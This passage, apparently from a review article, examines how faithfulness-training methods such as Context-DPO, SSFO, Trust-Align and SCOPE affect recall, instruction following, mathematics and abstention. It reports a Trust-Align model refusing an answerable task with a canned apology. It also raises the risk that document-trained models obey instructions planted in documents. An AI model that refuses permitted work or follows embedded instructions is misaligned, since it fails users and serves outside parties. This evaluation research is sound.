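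This study did not involve DPO, and the DPO papers do include tests with altered passages. But their scores on NQ-Open and SQuAD have the weakness Xu and colleagues found, because a model can often answer those questions from memory. Testing only on altered passages would not be enough either. In Context-DPO's training pairs the true answer is always the rejected one, so a model could reduce the loss by learning to avoid whatever it remembers, regardless of the passage. Such a model would do well on ConFiQA but badly on accurate documents.

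Si and colleagues' retest is evidence against that shortcut. They also tested the models on a factual version of ConFiQA, with the passages unaltered. After Context-DPO, Llama 3's accuracy was almost unchanged at 59.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5's rose from 68.4 to 78.2. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Context-DPO also slightly raised scores on NQ-Open and SQuAD. The trained models evidently can still give a true answer when the passage contains it.

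Xu and colleagues reduced bypass by training on both versions of a document. An added loss requires the model, when given either version, to score that version's answer above the other's by a set margin, so a model that always prefers the same answer cannot satisfy it. Bypass fell from 35.8 to 25.9 per cent and accuracy on the edited papers recovered to 42.7 per cent, though both are still worse than before distillation. Accuracy on the original papers fell by half a point. A DPO version would be easy to build from ConFiQA by using each answer once as the preferred answer and once as the rejected one, with the passage that supports the preferred answer in the prompt.

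Other recent benchmarks also keep the question fixed and vary only the context supplied with it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) supplies the right facts, the wrong ones, both or neither, and *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) compares four matched conditions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs documents that contain enough information with ones that do not. The results for the DPO methods do not include the share of questions on which the same model gives the original answer from the original passage and the new answer from the altered one. This share cannot be calculated from the separate averages, but NQ-Swap and ConFiQA are both built from true facts, so the researchers could measure it without writing new questions.

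## Factual recall and instruction following after training

Training a model to follow passages more closely could make it worse at answering questions without a passage or at following unrelated instructions. Bi and colleagues tested their Context-DPO models for lost factual accuracy, using multiple-choice questions without a document. Tang and colleagues tested SSFO models for damage to instruction following, and Wang and colleagues did the same for REFO models. All three groups concluded that the training did no harm. Their results rule out a collapse on these benchmarks, but the tests are too small and too indirect to rule out modest losses.

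### TruthfulQA without a document

Bi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, on four models before and after Context-DPO to check whether training for faithfulness made them less accurate. This seemed possible because earlier work by some of the same researchers suggested that making a model's own answers more accurate can make it less faithful to its context.

The multiple-choice version has three scores. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any false one. MC2 is the true answers' share of the probability that the model gives to all the listed answers. MC3 is the percentage of true answers that are more probable than every false one, averaged over the questions.

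| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 32.90 → 31.72 | 50.29 → 48.13 | 24.04 → 23.38 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 40.76 → 41.37 | 59.36 → 59.80 | 31.79 → 30.93 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 54.69 → 52.67 | 69.92 → 68.05 | 39.50 → 38.93 |
| Qwen2 7B instruct | 42.84 → 42.98 | 61.11 → 61.79 | 32.74 → 32.54 |

The MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores barely changed for Llama 3 and Qwen2, while Llama 2 lost up to 2.2 points and Mistral up to 2.0. Averaged over the three scores, Llama 2 lost 1.3 points and Mistral 1.5. The average across the four models fell by 0.61 points on MC1, 0.73 on MC2 and 0.57 on MC3, which matches Bi and colleagues' statement that the scores change by "no more than 1% on average". On MC1 and MC2, this average is small partly because slight gains for two models offset some of the larger losses for the other two.

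Mistral's fall on MC1 is about 16 of the benchmark's 817 questions. The scoring involves no random sampling, so a second run on the same model would give the same result, but a different set of questions might not. If training changed whether the model was right on $n$ questions, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would typically be about $\sqrt{n}$. A net loss of 16 would be twice the typical size if $n$ was 64, and so unlikely to be chance, but close to the typical size if $n$ was 200. Counting the changed answers would settle this, but the published table contains only the totals.

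MC3 fell for all four models, by at most 0.9 points. Overall, the scores suggest a small loss for Llama 2 and Mistral and little or no loss for the two newer models. Bi and colleagues, however, conclude that the training has "no negative impact" and recommend it as a standard part of alignment.

### Why misconceptions are a weak test of recall

TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, not the kind of fact that Context-DPO penalises, such as Kyiv being in Europe. A model could become much worse at recalling such facts without scoring lower on TruthfulQA.

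MC2 scoring can also hide a general weakening of memory, because the model has learned popular misconceptions as well as truths, and training may weaken its recall of both. Suppose the true answers to a question have a total probability of 0.06 and the false ones 0.04, which gives an MC2 score of 0.6. If training halves both, the score is still $0.03/(0.03+0.02) = 0.6$, even though the model is now half as likely to give one of those answers.

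The model also only has to rank the listed answers, not write its own. Recognising a fact is usually easier than recalling it, so this format could miss the kind of loss that a user would notice first. A higher score also doesn't simply mean more knowledge. When Lin and colleagues introduced the benchmark, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, because they had learned the misconceptions better.

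Bi and colleagues could test factual recall more directly by asking the models ConFiQA's questions without the passages, before and after training. Half of the questions could concern facts that appeared as negatives in the training pairs, and the other half could concern facts that did not. A drop in accuracy on only the penalised facts would show that the penalty had spread to closed-book answers, while a similar drop on both halves would suggest more general damage.

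Two related methods give a little more evidence about recall. *SI-FACT* (2025), which trains on self-generated data with a contrastive method instead of DPO, reports that the score on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA barely changed. Duong and colleagues applied SCOPE to a version of Llama 2 7B trained on Alpaca's general instructions, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The average over five benchmarks rose from 49.4 to 49.6 per cent, but the score on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, fell from 41.1 to 39.8.

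Duong and colleagues say that the benchmarks on which SCOPE did better depend more on understanding the context than on general knowledge. MMLU depends heavily on general knowledge, so the results are consistent with a small shift from recalling facts towards reading the context. One model and one training run are weak evidence for such a shift, but the results show how an average score can hide one.

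### Instruction following on FollowBench

A model's FollowBench score is the number of consecutive levels, out of five, that it satisfies. The table gives the average scores from the SSFO and REFO papers. The modified-loss row covers SSFO-λ and Att-REFO. ChatQA is a model that its developers tuned on about 30,000 conversations and questions with documents, without DPO.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, SSFO paper | Qwen2.5 7B, SSFO paper | Llama 3 8B, REFO paper | Qwen2.5 7B, REFO paper | Mistral 7B, REFO paper |
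|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.54 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.90 | 2.32 |
| SSFO or REFO | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.81 | 2.92 | 2.58 |
| The same with modified loss | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.87 | 2.31 |
| Context-DPO | 2.46 | 2.64 | 2.65 | 2.89 | 2.52 |
| DeCoRe | 2.46 | 2.56 | 2.65 | 2.73 | 2.29 |
| CAD | 0.92 | 1.22 | – | – | – |
| ChatQA | 1.04 | – | 1.09 | – | – |
| SCOPE | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
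| Trust-Align | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.60 | – |

SSFO and REFO scored above the untrained model in all five comparisons, and the modified losses scored below it in all five. Most of the differences are tiny. The averages in the SSFO paper come from category scores that Tang and colleagues had already rounded to one decimal place, which could shift each average by up to 0.05. Qwen's gain of 0.02 from SSFO might therefore be a small loss.

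Llama's gain of 0.16 is larger, but it could still be due to chance. FollowBench's 820 instructions form 164 groups of five. If the groups' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 5, the average has a standard error of $1.8/\sqrt{164}\approx 0.14$. Neither paper gives error bars for these scores.

The untrained models' scores also vary between the two papers. Llama 3 scored 2.54 in the earlier paper and 2.75 in the later one, and Qwen2.5 scored 2.68 and 2.90. These gaps are larger than any change either team attributes to SSFO or REFO, apart from Mistral's rise of 0.26. Context-DPO and DeCoRe also scored about 0.2 higher in the later paper. The later paper's lower sampling temperature is a likely cause, since less random wording gives a model fewer chances to break a constraint. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons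 between the two.

The consistent direction of the changes is more informative than the size of any one. Penalising the negative more heavily and giving extra weight to attentive answers are different modifications, yet both eliminated the gain. Perhaps pushing harder for faithfulness slightly weakens instruction following.

### What a stable average can hide

Qwen's average hardly changed under SSFO, but its score fell from 3.5 to 3.1 for "situation" constraints, which set a scenario that the reply has to suit. Gains of 0.3 for style, 0.1 for format and 0.1 for mixed constraints offset this drop, and the content score stayed at 2.6.

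The fall may be less serious than it looks. Each category contains only a few dozen groups, and a model that fails the first level of a group scores zero for that group even if it passes all the later levels. In a category of 30 groups, a fall of 0.4 means 12 levels lost in total. The model could lose that many by failing early in three groups it had previously completed.

Qwen's score on situation constraints also fell below the untrained model's 3.5 with every other method in the table, to 3.3 with Context-DPO, 3.2 with DeCoRe and 3.0 with SSFO-λ. DeCoRe does not change the weights, so training cannot explain its lower score. Either several different methods all weaken this skill, or the untrained model scored high by chance. A few more runs of the untrained model would show which.

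Tang and colleagues also suggest that SSFO makes the model attend more closely to the source text, because Llama's score on content constraints rose from 2.6 to 2.8. But Llama's scores for situation and format rose by more, 0.3 each, and Qwen's content score did not rise. The changes are so small that the category scores are more useful for spotting possible problems than for explaining gains.

### The collapse of Trust-Align and SCOPE

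Trust-Align and SCOPE left the models almost unable to pass FollowBench. A Llama 3 score of 0.12 means the model usually failed even the first level. Both methods use preference training for faithfulness, so this kind of training can damage instruction following, even if SSFO and REFO avoid the problem.

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align. Its training set has 19,000 pairs, although Tang and colleagues list about 15,000. Each prompt contains a question and several retrieved documents. If the documents support an answer, the preferred reply is a series of statements with numbered citations, which GPT-4 assembles from claims known to be correct. Otherwise, the preferred reply is a fixed apology. The rejected replies come from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B that tends to answer without support,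 refuse without reason or cite badly.

Tang and colleagues show one of the resulting failures. The instruction supplies a short biography of Michael DenDekker, a New York assemblyman, and asks for a category, the sentiment, the named entities and the main topic, all of which can be answered from the text. The Trust-Align model replies that it "couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results", repeating almost word for word the apology in its training data. The SSFO model completes all four parts and adds an unrequested explanation of the sentiment.

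Given this example, the most obvious explanation is a habit of refusing. Song and colleagues selected their negatives from roughly 41,000 faulty replies, about 13,000 of which answered a question that the documents could not support. The apology is the preferred reply in such cases, so it probably appears in about a third of the training pairs. A model could learn to apologise whenever a prompt doesn't look like a question with search results.

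Refusals may not explain the whole collapse. Trust-Align's version of Qwen scored 1.5 on situation constraints and 0.1 on format, so it evidently attempted some of the tasks. It may have answered many others with cited statements when the instruction called for a table or a poem. The failures that were refusals could be counted by searching the saved replies for the apology.

SCOPE's collapse needs a different explanation. Duong and colleagues designed it for specialised models and started from a pre-trained one, whereas Tang and colleagues trained it on the SSFO data. If Tang and colleagues also started from a pre-trained model, the low score would reflect skills the model had never learned. If they started from a chat model, the ordinary fine-tuning before DPO may have replaced its general behaviour with that of a search engine's answer box.

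The SCOPE models could still answer questions from supplied passages. With Llama 3, SCOPE scored 80.4 per cent on NQ-Open, which pairs ordinary questions with supporting passages. This is slightly above the untrained model's score. A model that had begun to produce gibberish could not do that, so the damage was probably limited to tasks unlike those in its training data. When Duong and colleagues trained on Alpaca, the average over general benchmarks hardly changed, which also suggests that narrow data caused more of the damage than the method did. However, those benchmarks do not test whether a model follows constraints.

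### Why the comparison cannot isolate the cause

Trust-Align differs from SSFO in several ways, any of which could have caused the collapse, alone or in combination. It uses more than twenty times as many pairs, takes its preferred replies from GPT-4 and its negatives from a different model, requires citations, and teaches the model to refuse.

The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the differences in scores by itself. Tang and colleagues list about 5,000 training examples for both Context-DPO and SCOPE, yet Llama 3 scored 2.46 with Context-DPO and 0.16 with SCOPE. ChatQA used the most data and did better than Trust-Align and SCOPE. REFO's five rounds also used far more data than SSFO's 800 pairs, and its scores did not fall. But REFO updates only a small set of added weights, which may protect the model's other abilities.

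A low FollowBench score does not prove that training made the model forget anything. CAD cut Llama 3's score from 2.54 to 0.92 without changing the model's weights. CAD depends on comparing predictions with and without a document, and many FollowBench instructions have no separate document. Distorting the model's choice of words at every step was enough to cause the drop.

Changing one feature of Trust-Align at a time would separate the causes. Song and colleagues have already trained a version of Llama 3 without the unanswerable questions. It answered every question in one of their tests, while the version trained on the full dataset answered 56 per cent. Running the first model on FollowBench would show how much of the collapse comes from the refusals. Training on a random 800 of the 19,000 pairs would test the effect of the amount of data, and removing the citations from the preferred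 replies would test the effect of style.

### The case for self-generated pairs

Tang and colleagues attribute SSFO's good result to the small number of examples and to pairs that already match the model's own style.

The argument about style has some support in how training works. A language model gives every possible next token a score, $s_i$, and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i$. The effect of a token's own score on its log-probability is

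$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial s_i}=1-p_i$$

so an update that favours a token pushes its score with a strength of $1-p_i$. If the model already gives the token a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, as it might be for a citation mark in the middle of a sentence, the push is 0.99. An answer that the model wrote from the same prompt consists mostly of tokens it considered likely, so favouring that answer changes the scores less than favouring one by GPT-4.

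This applies better to SSFO's preferred answers than to its rejected ones, which the model may be much less likely to produce once the passage is in the prompt. The training updates against the rejected answers can then be large, even though the model generated them itself.

Context-DPO is a more serious problem for the argument because it avoids a collapse without self-generated answers. Its answers come from templates, yet its FollowBench score fell by only 0.08 points with Llama 3 and 0.04 with Qwen2.5 in the SSFO paper, and rose by 0.20 with Mistral in the REFO paper.

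In both Context-DPO and SSFO, the two answers in a pair resemble each other. In Context-DPO they are almost identical, so the training updates on the shared words largely cancel and the model learns little about the template. In Trust-Align, the two replies differ in style as well as faithfulness, so the model can also learn the preferred reply's style. Keeping the style similar within each pair may therefore matter more than who wrote the answers.

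Even this does not fully protect a model's style. After Context-DPO, Llama 2 began to answer many ConFiQA questions with only a name. Llama 2 was not among the models scored on FollowBench, so nobody has shown whether it also does this when a user asks for a paragraph.

### What these tests leave out

All the FollowBench results come from two teams with members in common, each testing its own methods. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026) separately tests a related kind of training, which rewards models for answering when the context is sufficient and abstaining when it is not. The trained models generally followed instructions as well as the originals or better, as measured by IFEval. This is encouraging for faithfulness training in general, but may not carry over to DPO on from-memory negatives. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes IFEval as a benchmark that verifies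 instructions by fixed rules, which makes its scores reproducible. Running it on the SSFO, REFO and Context-DPO models would take little compute, and the scores would not depend on a judge.

TruthfulQA and FollowBench are also weak tests of ordinary conversation, in which a user might ask for advice, change the subject or refer back to an earlier message. A model trained with SSFO might, for example, begin a reply with "Based on the passages" in a chat that contained no passages. Researchers could test for this by giving the model a few hundred everyday requests and counting how often it mentions a source that does not exist.

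Safety behaviour is a more pressing gap. Razin and colleagues found that DPO cut a model's refusals of unsafe requests by more than half, even though the training pairs favoured refusal. Faithfulness pairs have a different purpose, but training on them can also make both answers less probable and unintended responses more probable. SSFO also discards every "I don't know" reply, so its preferred answers nearly always comply with the request. Measuring refusals of harmful requests before and after training would show any change. A fuller test would place the harmful instruction inside the document, since a model trained to follow documents might be more likely to obey instructions it finds there.

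Long documents remain untested too. The passages in SSFO's training data are short, and so are most FollowBench prompts. But a RAG system may give the model many pages, with the user's instructions at the beginning or the end. A model that has learned to give more weight to the supplied text could overlook those instructions, and neither benchmark would detect it.

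## Reasoning and mathematics after training

The papers on Context-DPO, SSFO and REFO base their claims of no harm on TruthfulQA or FollowBench. Neither benchmark tests mathematics or long chains of reasoning, so a model could keep its scores and still get worse at five-step word problems. Training with SCOPE, which uses DPO, lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points, but its rejected answers are not the model's answers from memory. The closest evidence on mathematics comes from methods that use a different loss or that push a model towards the document without training it.

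### A small fall after contrastive tuning

*SI-FACT* (September 2025), like SSFO, has the model write its own training data. Llama 3 8B Instruct receives a SQuAD passage, a question and the reference answer. It rewords the answer to make a positive example, then writes three deliberately flawed negatives. The first adds information not in the passage, the second contradicts the passage and the third fails to answer the question. SSFO's negatives are instead closed-book answers, whose mistakes are not deliberate. For a passage stating that the first civilian Humvee appeared in 1992, SI-FACT's first negative gives the right year but adds an invented story about a film cameo, the second gives 1989, and the third remarks on who owned the first two vehicles.

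The loss also differs from DPO's. It compares the internal vectors that the model produces at the end of each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{s_i^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the reference answer and its rewording, $s_i^{-}$ is the similarity between the reference answer and a negative, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. Training pulls the vectors for the faithful answers together and pushes those for the negatives away. The formula does not include the probability of any answer, so the loss does not directly penalise any wording.

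The general-ability scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | 71.00 | 71.40 | +0.40 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 67.40 | 66.60 | −0.80 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 65.40 | 64.71 | −0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | Difficult school science questions | 74.41 | 72.48 | −1.93 |

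The paper reports the HellaSwag change as −0.75, which does not match the two scores it gives. It describes the losses as a minor and acceptable trade-off for better faithfulness. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 57.3 to 76.0 per cent on one test with misleading passages, and from 39.9 to 54.2 per cent on another.

Whether the GSM8K fall is real depends on the size of the test. The full test set has 1,319 problems, so a score near 67 per cent has a standard error of

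$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{1319}}\approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. A fall of 0.8 would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.8.

The test may have been even smaller, because all four TriviaQA and GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 questions each. With 1,319 GSM8K problems, 878 correct answers give 66.57 per cent and 879 give 66.64, so a score of 66.60 would be possible only if it had first been rounded to one decimal place. If the sample was 500, the GSM8K score fell by only four problems.

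Both models presumably answered the same problems, so, as with TruthfulQA, counting the problems that only one of them solved would give a more precise comparison. On the full set, a fall of 0.8 points is about 11 problems. That would be twice the typical chance difference only if no more than about 30 outcomes had changed, which is very few after further training. The paper gives only the totals, so the fall cannot be distinguished from noise.

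The ARC-Challenge result is more worrying. If the test used the standard 1,172 questions, the model answered about 23 fewer correctly after training. That drop would be hard to attribute to chance if fewer than about 130 answers changed.

### Detecting a two-point loss

A two-point loss would matter to someone choosing between training methods, and most of these tests are too small to find it. Let $D$ be the share of problems on which the original and trained models have different outcomes, and $\delta$ the loss to be detected. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a paired test needs roughly

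$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,D}{\delta^2}$$

problems. With $\delta=0.02$, the numbers are as follows.

| Comparison | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, 5% of outcomes change | 980 |
| Paired, 10% of outcomes change | 1,960 |
| Paired, 20% of outcomes change | 3,920 |
| Separate problems for each model, scores near 67% | 8,700 per model |

GSM8K alone is large enough only if fewer than about 7 per cent of outcomes change. Adding the full MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems, would make the combined set large enough even if nearly a third of outcomes changed.

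Random sampling makes the test weaker, because the same model will give different answers to some problems each time it attempts them. Researchers can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, or reduce it by averaging several attempts at each problem. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because a large test can show that one trained model got worse, but not whether training another with the same method would have the same effect.

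A useful control would be a copy of the model trained with the same number of DPO updates on ordinary preference pairs that do not involve documents. If its reasoning and mathematics scores fell as much as the faithfulness-trained model's, the likely cause would be further training of any kind. A confidence interval for the difference would be more useful than saying it is not significant, since a small test will nearly always give that result.

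### Reinforcement learning and the choice of training data

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026) has the widest set of general tests. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to reward the model for answering when the context supports an answer and abstaining when it doesn't. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

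The study compares eight mixes of training data. Three of them combine multi-hop and single-hop questions. In two of these, one type of question always has a sufficient context and the other never does. In the third, called "paired", every question appears with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. The other five mixes differ in the percentage of training examples that have a sufficient context. Each cell below gives the percentage scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, in that order.

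| Training data | AMC | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.8 / 17.2 / 59.0 | 2.2 / 4.1 / 22.0 | 33.4 / 35.0 / 79.8 | 36.1 / 29.7 / 34.9 | 29.3 / 31.8 / 44.4 | 76.9 / 73.0 / 82.8 |
| Only multi-hop sufficient | 19.3 / 16.9 / 59.2 | 4.0 / 5.9 / 22.4 | 38.6 / 36.4 / 79.4 | 35.6 / 29.9 / 34.7 | 25.8 / 26.8 / 42.9 | 80.3 / 73.6 / 84.4 |
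| Only single-hop sufficient | 18.5 / 17.8 / 58.0 | 2.7 / 4.7 / 23.4 | 36.2 / 37.6 / 81.0 | 35.5 / 29.1 / 32.8 | 35.4 / 27.3 / 44.4 | 79.5 / 71.7 / 84.1 |
| Paired | 19.4 / 17.8 / 57.2 | 4.2 / 5.4 / 21.5 | 38.0 / 35.0 / 81.4 | 36.6 / 29.1 / 31.0 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 41.4 | 77.8 / 74.8 / 83.6 |
| 0% sufficient | 16.4 / 15.1 / 58.4 | 3.0 / 5.4 / 21.9 | 31.8 / 34.6 / 80.8 | 34.2 / 29.0 / 30.9 | 26.3 / 26.8 / 48.0 | 78.8 / 74.1 / 84.6 |
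| 25% sufficient | 17.3 / 15.1 / 57.8 | 3.3 / 5.6 / 22.3 | 34.6 / 35.0 / 80.0 | 36.4 / 29.3 / 32.8 | 30.8 / 28.8 / 46.5 | 77.4 / 74.8 / 84.2 |
| 50% sufficient | 18.4 / 18.1 / 58.4 | 3.3 / 4.9 / 22.2 | 34.6 / 36.2 / 81.0 | 36.2 / 29.3 / 32.3 | 25.3 / 24.2 / 43.9 | 78.9 / 72.5 / 83.4 |
| 75% sufficient | 17.6 / 17.8 / 57.2 | 3.2 / 4.2 / 22.1 | 37.6 / 36.6 / 81.4 | 35.9 / 29.7 / 35.4 | 27.8 / 28.8 / 42.4 | 78.5 / 74.3 / 84.4 |
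| 100% sufficient | 18.5 / 19.0 / 57.4 | 4.2 / 5.2 / 22.6 | 36.8 / 34.6 / 83.8 | 36.6 / 30.3 / 35.7 | 27.8 / 26.8 / 41.4 | 78.4 / 73.5 / 84.6 |

AMC and AIME are American school mathematics competitions, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH. The study also included AIME 2025, on which Qwen3's score stayed between 17.0 and 18.5 per cent and the Llama models solved almost no problems.

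Training did not generally lower the mathematics scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 each improved on MATH500 with seven of the eight mixes. The study's prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step before answering. If the training runs also used this prompt, practising this reasoning may have helped raise the scores.

Llama 3.2 3B lost between 3 and 8 points with every mix on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, the version used here has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The eight falls are also not independent evidence, because all of them compare with the same original score. If the original model scored high by luck, every trained version would appear to have got worse. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the original model was not far above that.

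The clearest sign of harm is on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Qwen3's score fell from 34.9 to 31.0 per cent with paired contexts and to 30.9 when no example had a sufficient context. The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a fall of nearly 4 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. All three models scored lower after training only on insufficient contexts and slightly higher after training only on sufficient ones. The study's conclusion that faithfulness training does not affect general capabilities is too strong for Qwen3.

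The pattern suggests that the loss came more from learning to decline than from learning to read closely. A model that replies "I don't know" to a multiple-choice question scores nothing, even if it could have picked the right option. Format may also play a part. Before training, Qwen3 scored more than twice as high as Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500 but slightly lower on MMLU-Pro, so the prompt or the way the software extracted answers may have lowered its MMLU-Pro score. Counting refusals and unreadable answers in the saved replies would separate these explanations from a real loss of knowledge. SSFO discards "I don't know" replies, so it should make a model less prone to refusing than Trust-Align, which trains on many refusals.

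*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. The model is trained on multi-hop questions with documents, and a larger model checks whether the required evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. The update reinforces only the supported sentences when an answer scores well, and penalises only the unsupported ones when it scores badly.

The FaithRL model, which had not trained on mathematics, solved 1,146 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems (86.9 per cent). A model trained by ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, solved 954 (72.3 per cent). On MATH500 they solved 268 and 233 problems (53.6 and 46.6 per cent). The GSM8K gap is far too large to be chance, but the comparison does not include the model before either training, so both methods may have damaged its arithmetic, with FaithRL damaging it less.

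Gui and colleagues argue that the model reasons better, rather than just guessing better, because faithful steps in correct solutions rose from 52.3 to 68.3 per cent of all steps on GSM8K. That total includes steps in wrong solutions, so the percentage rises automatically when the model solves more problems. Counting only the steps in correct solutions, the faithful share rose from 72.7 to 79.5 per cent, a smaller but still clear improvement.

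CANOE, which also uses reinforcement learning, provides less evidence on this question. In their conference paper, Si and colleagues check general ability by removing the passages from FaithEval and asking for the factual answers. The trained models did about as well as the originals, which suggests they still recall common facts, but the test involves no calculation. CANOE did improve scores on questions that require reasoning over supplied text. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ConFiQA's multi-hop questions rose from 55.9 to 80.1 per cent, and on the multi-conflict set from 49.1 to 79.8. A model could make those gains by trusting each fact in the passage more, without reasoning any better.

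### Steering without changing the weights

Researchers can also push a model towards its document by editing its internal state while it runs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They select between 8 and 15 features that promote following the passage, and add each feature's vector to the model's state at the last token of the prompt:

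$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $h$ is the original state, $v$ the feature's vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. On NQ-Swap questions where the models had ignored the passage, steering made them follow it in 51 to 79 per cent of cases.

MMLU scores changed by less than 0.2 points for all three models, but GSM8K scores, given in per cent, fell every time. The columns for steered models show which dataset Zhang and colleagues used to choose the features. Macnoise, like NQ-Swap, contains passages with substituted answers.

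| Model | Unsteered | Steered, NQ-Swap | Steered, Macnoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 33.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.6 | 61.6 | 61.0 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only the largest fall, 5.2 points for Llama 3 8B, is clear on its own. But all six scores fell, and an older method that edits many more features lost 3.2 to 9.6 points. Steering at every token instead of only the last one did more damage. The new method then lost 0.7 to 9.4 points on MMLU, while the older one dropped to roughly the level of guessing and produced fragments of web addresses.

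The weights never changed, so the models cannot have forgotten any mathematics. The push must have interfered with their use of it. The problem probably did not show in MMLU scores because each question requires only a single choice, whereas a GSM8K solution takes several steps and an early mistake affects the final answer. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a faithfulness method preserves mathematical ability.

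The size of these losses is not a reliable guide to the losses from DPO, because steering pushes the model the same way on every prompt, including a word problem with no document. A model trained with DPO might learn to change its behaviour only when it has a document to follow.

### How following documents could harm reasoning

A word problem rarely states everything needed to solve it. If a baker fills three boxes with a dozen rolls each, the solver has to know that a dozen is twelve. A model that has learned not to rely on its memory whenever the prompt contains text might fail to use that fact, or reply that the text does not give it. To test this, researchers could write each problem in two versions, one that states the background facts and one that leaves them out. A drop in accuracy on only the second version would suggest that the model uses background knowledge less. MMLU-Pro and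 GPQA also depend on such knowledge, but they test other skills at the same time.

Training could also shorten the model's answers. After Context-DPO, Llama 2 often replied to ConFiQA questions with only a name. On a maths problem, a model that gives only a number skips the working that makes a correct answer likely. Copying is a related risk. When Si and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers alone, it summarised an article about a comedy club's recovery as "Comedy clubs." On GSM8K, a model with the same habit might give wrong answers that repeat a number from the problem, which a script could count.

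Reasoning length is easy to measure, but shorter reasoning is not always worse. The FaithRL model used about 15 per cent fewer steps than the GRPO model on GSM8K and 34 per cent fewer on MATH500, and solved more problems on both. It is better to run the test twice, once with the plain question and once with an explicit request for step-by-step working. If the drop in accuracy disappears in the second run, training has changed how the model answers by default but not its ability to solve the problems.

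General drift is harder to pin down, because it need not have anything to do with documents. Updates on document prompts can also change how the model does arithmetic, and DPO's reference model does not prevent this. Reinforcement learning often adds an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model, as CANOE does, but that penalty applies only to training prompts, and Gui and colleagues switched it off. Researchers could measure the drift directly on mathematics problems:

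$$\text{drift}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is a solution written by the reference model. The result is zero if the two models give every solution the same probability, and grows as the trained model moves away from the reference. Drift can be harmless, so accuracy should be measured too, preferably on plain arithmetic and short programs that require neither a document nor outside facts. Testing copies of the model saved throughout training would show whether accuracy falls as drift grows. These tests are more important for REFO than for SSFO because REFO trains for longer.

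## Behaviour when the document lacks the answer or is false

Most of the faithfulness benchmarks discussed so far give the model a passage that contains an answer, and score the model on whether it gives that answer. But a real search result may cover the right subject and omit the fact in question. A faithful model should then say that it doesn't know. A search result may also state the fact wrongly, and people disagree about what the model should do in that case.

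### When the passage lacks the answer

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark that presents each question twice, once with a sufficient passage and once with a nearly identical one that lacks the answer. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one mentions only "compulsory education". The 3,344 pairs include multi-hop questions, SQuAD questions, and ConFiQA questions with both true and counterfactual passages. The prompt instructs the model to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if the passage is not enough.

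*Over-answering* is the share of insufficient passages on which the model answers anyway. *Over-abstention* is the share of sufficient passages on which it declines. The last column of the table below gives the share of questions on which the model answers correctly from the sufficient passage and abstains on the insufficient one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both right |
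|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
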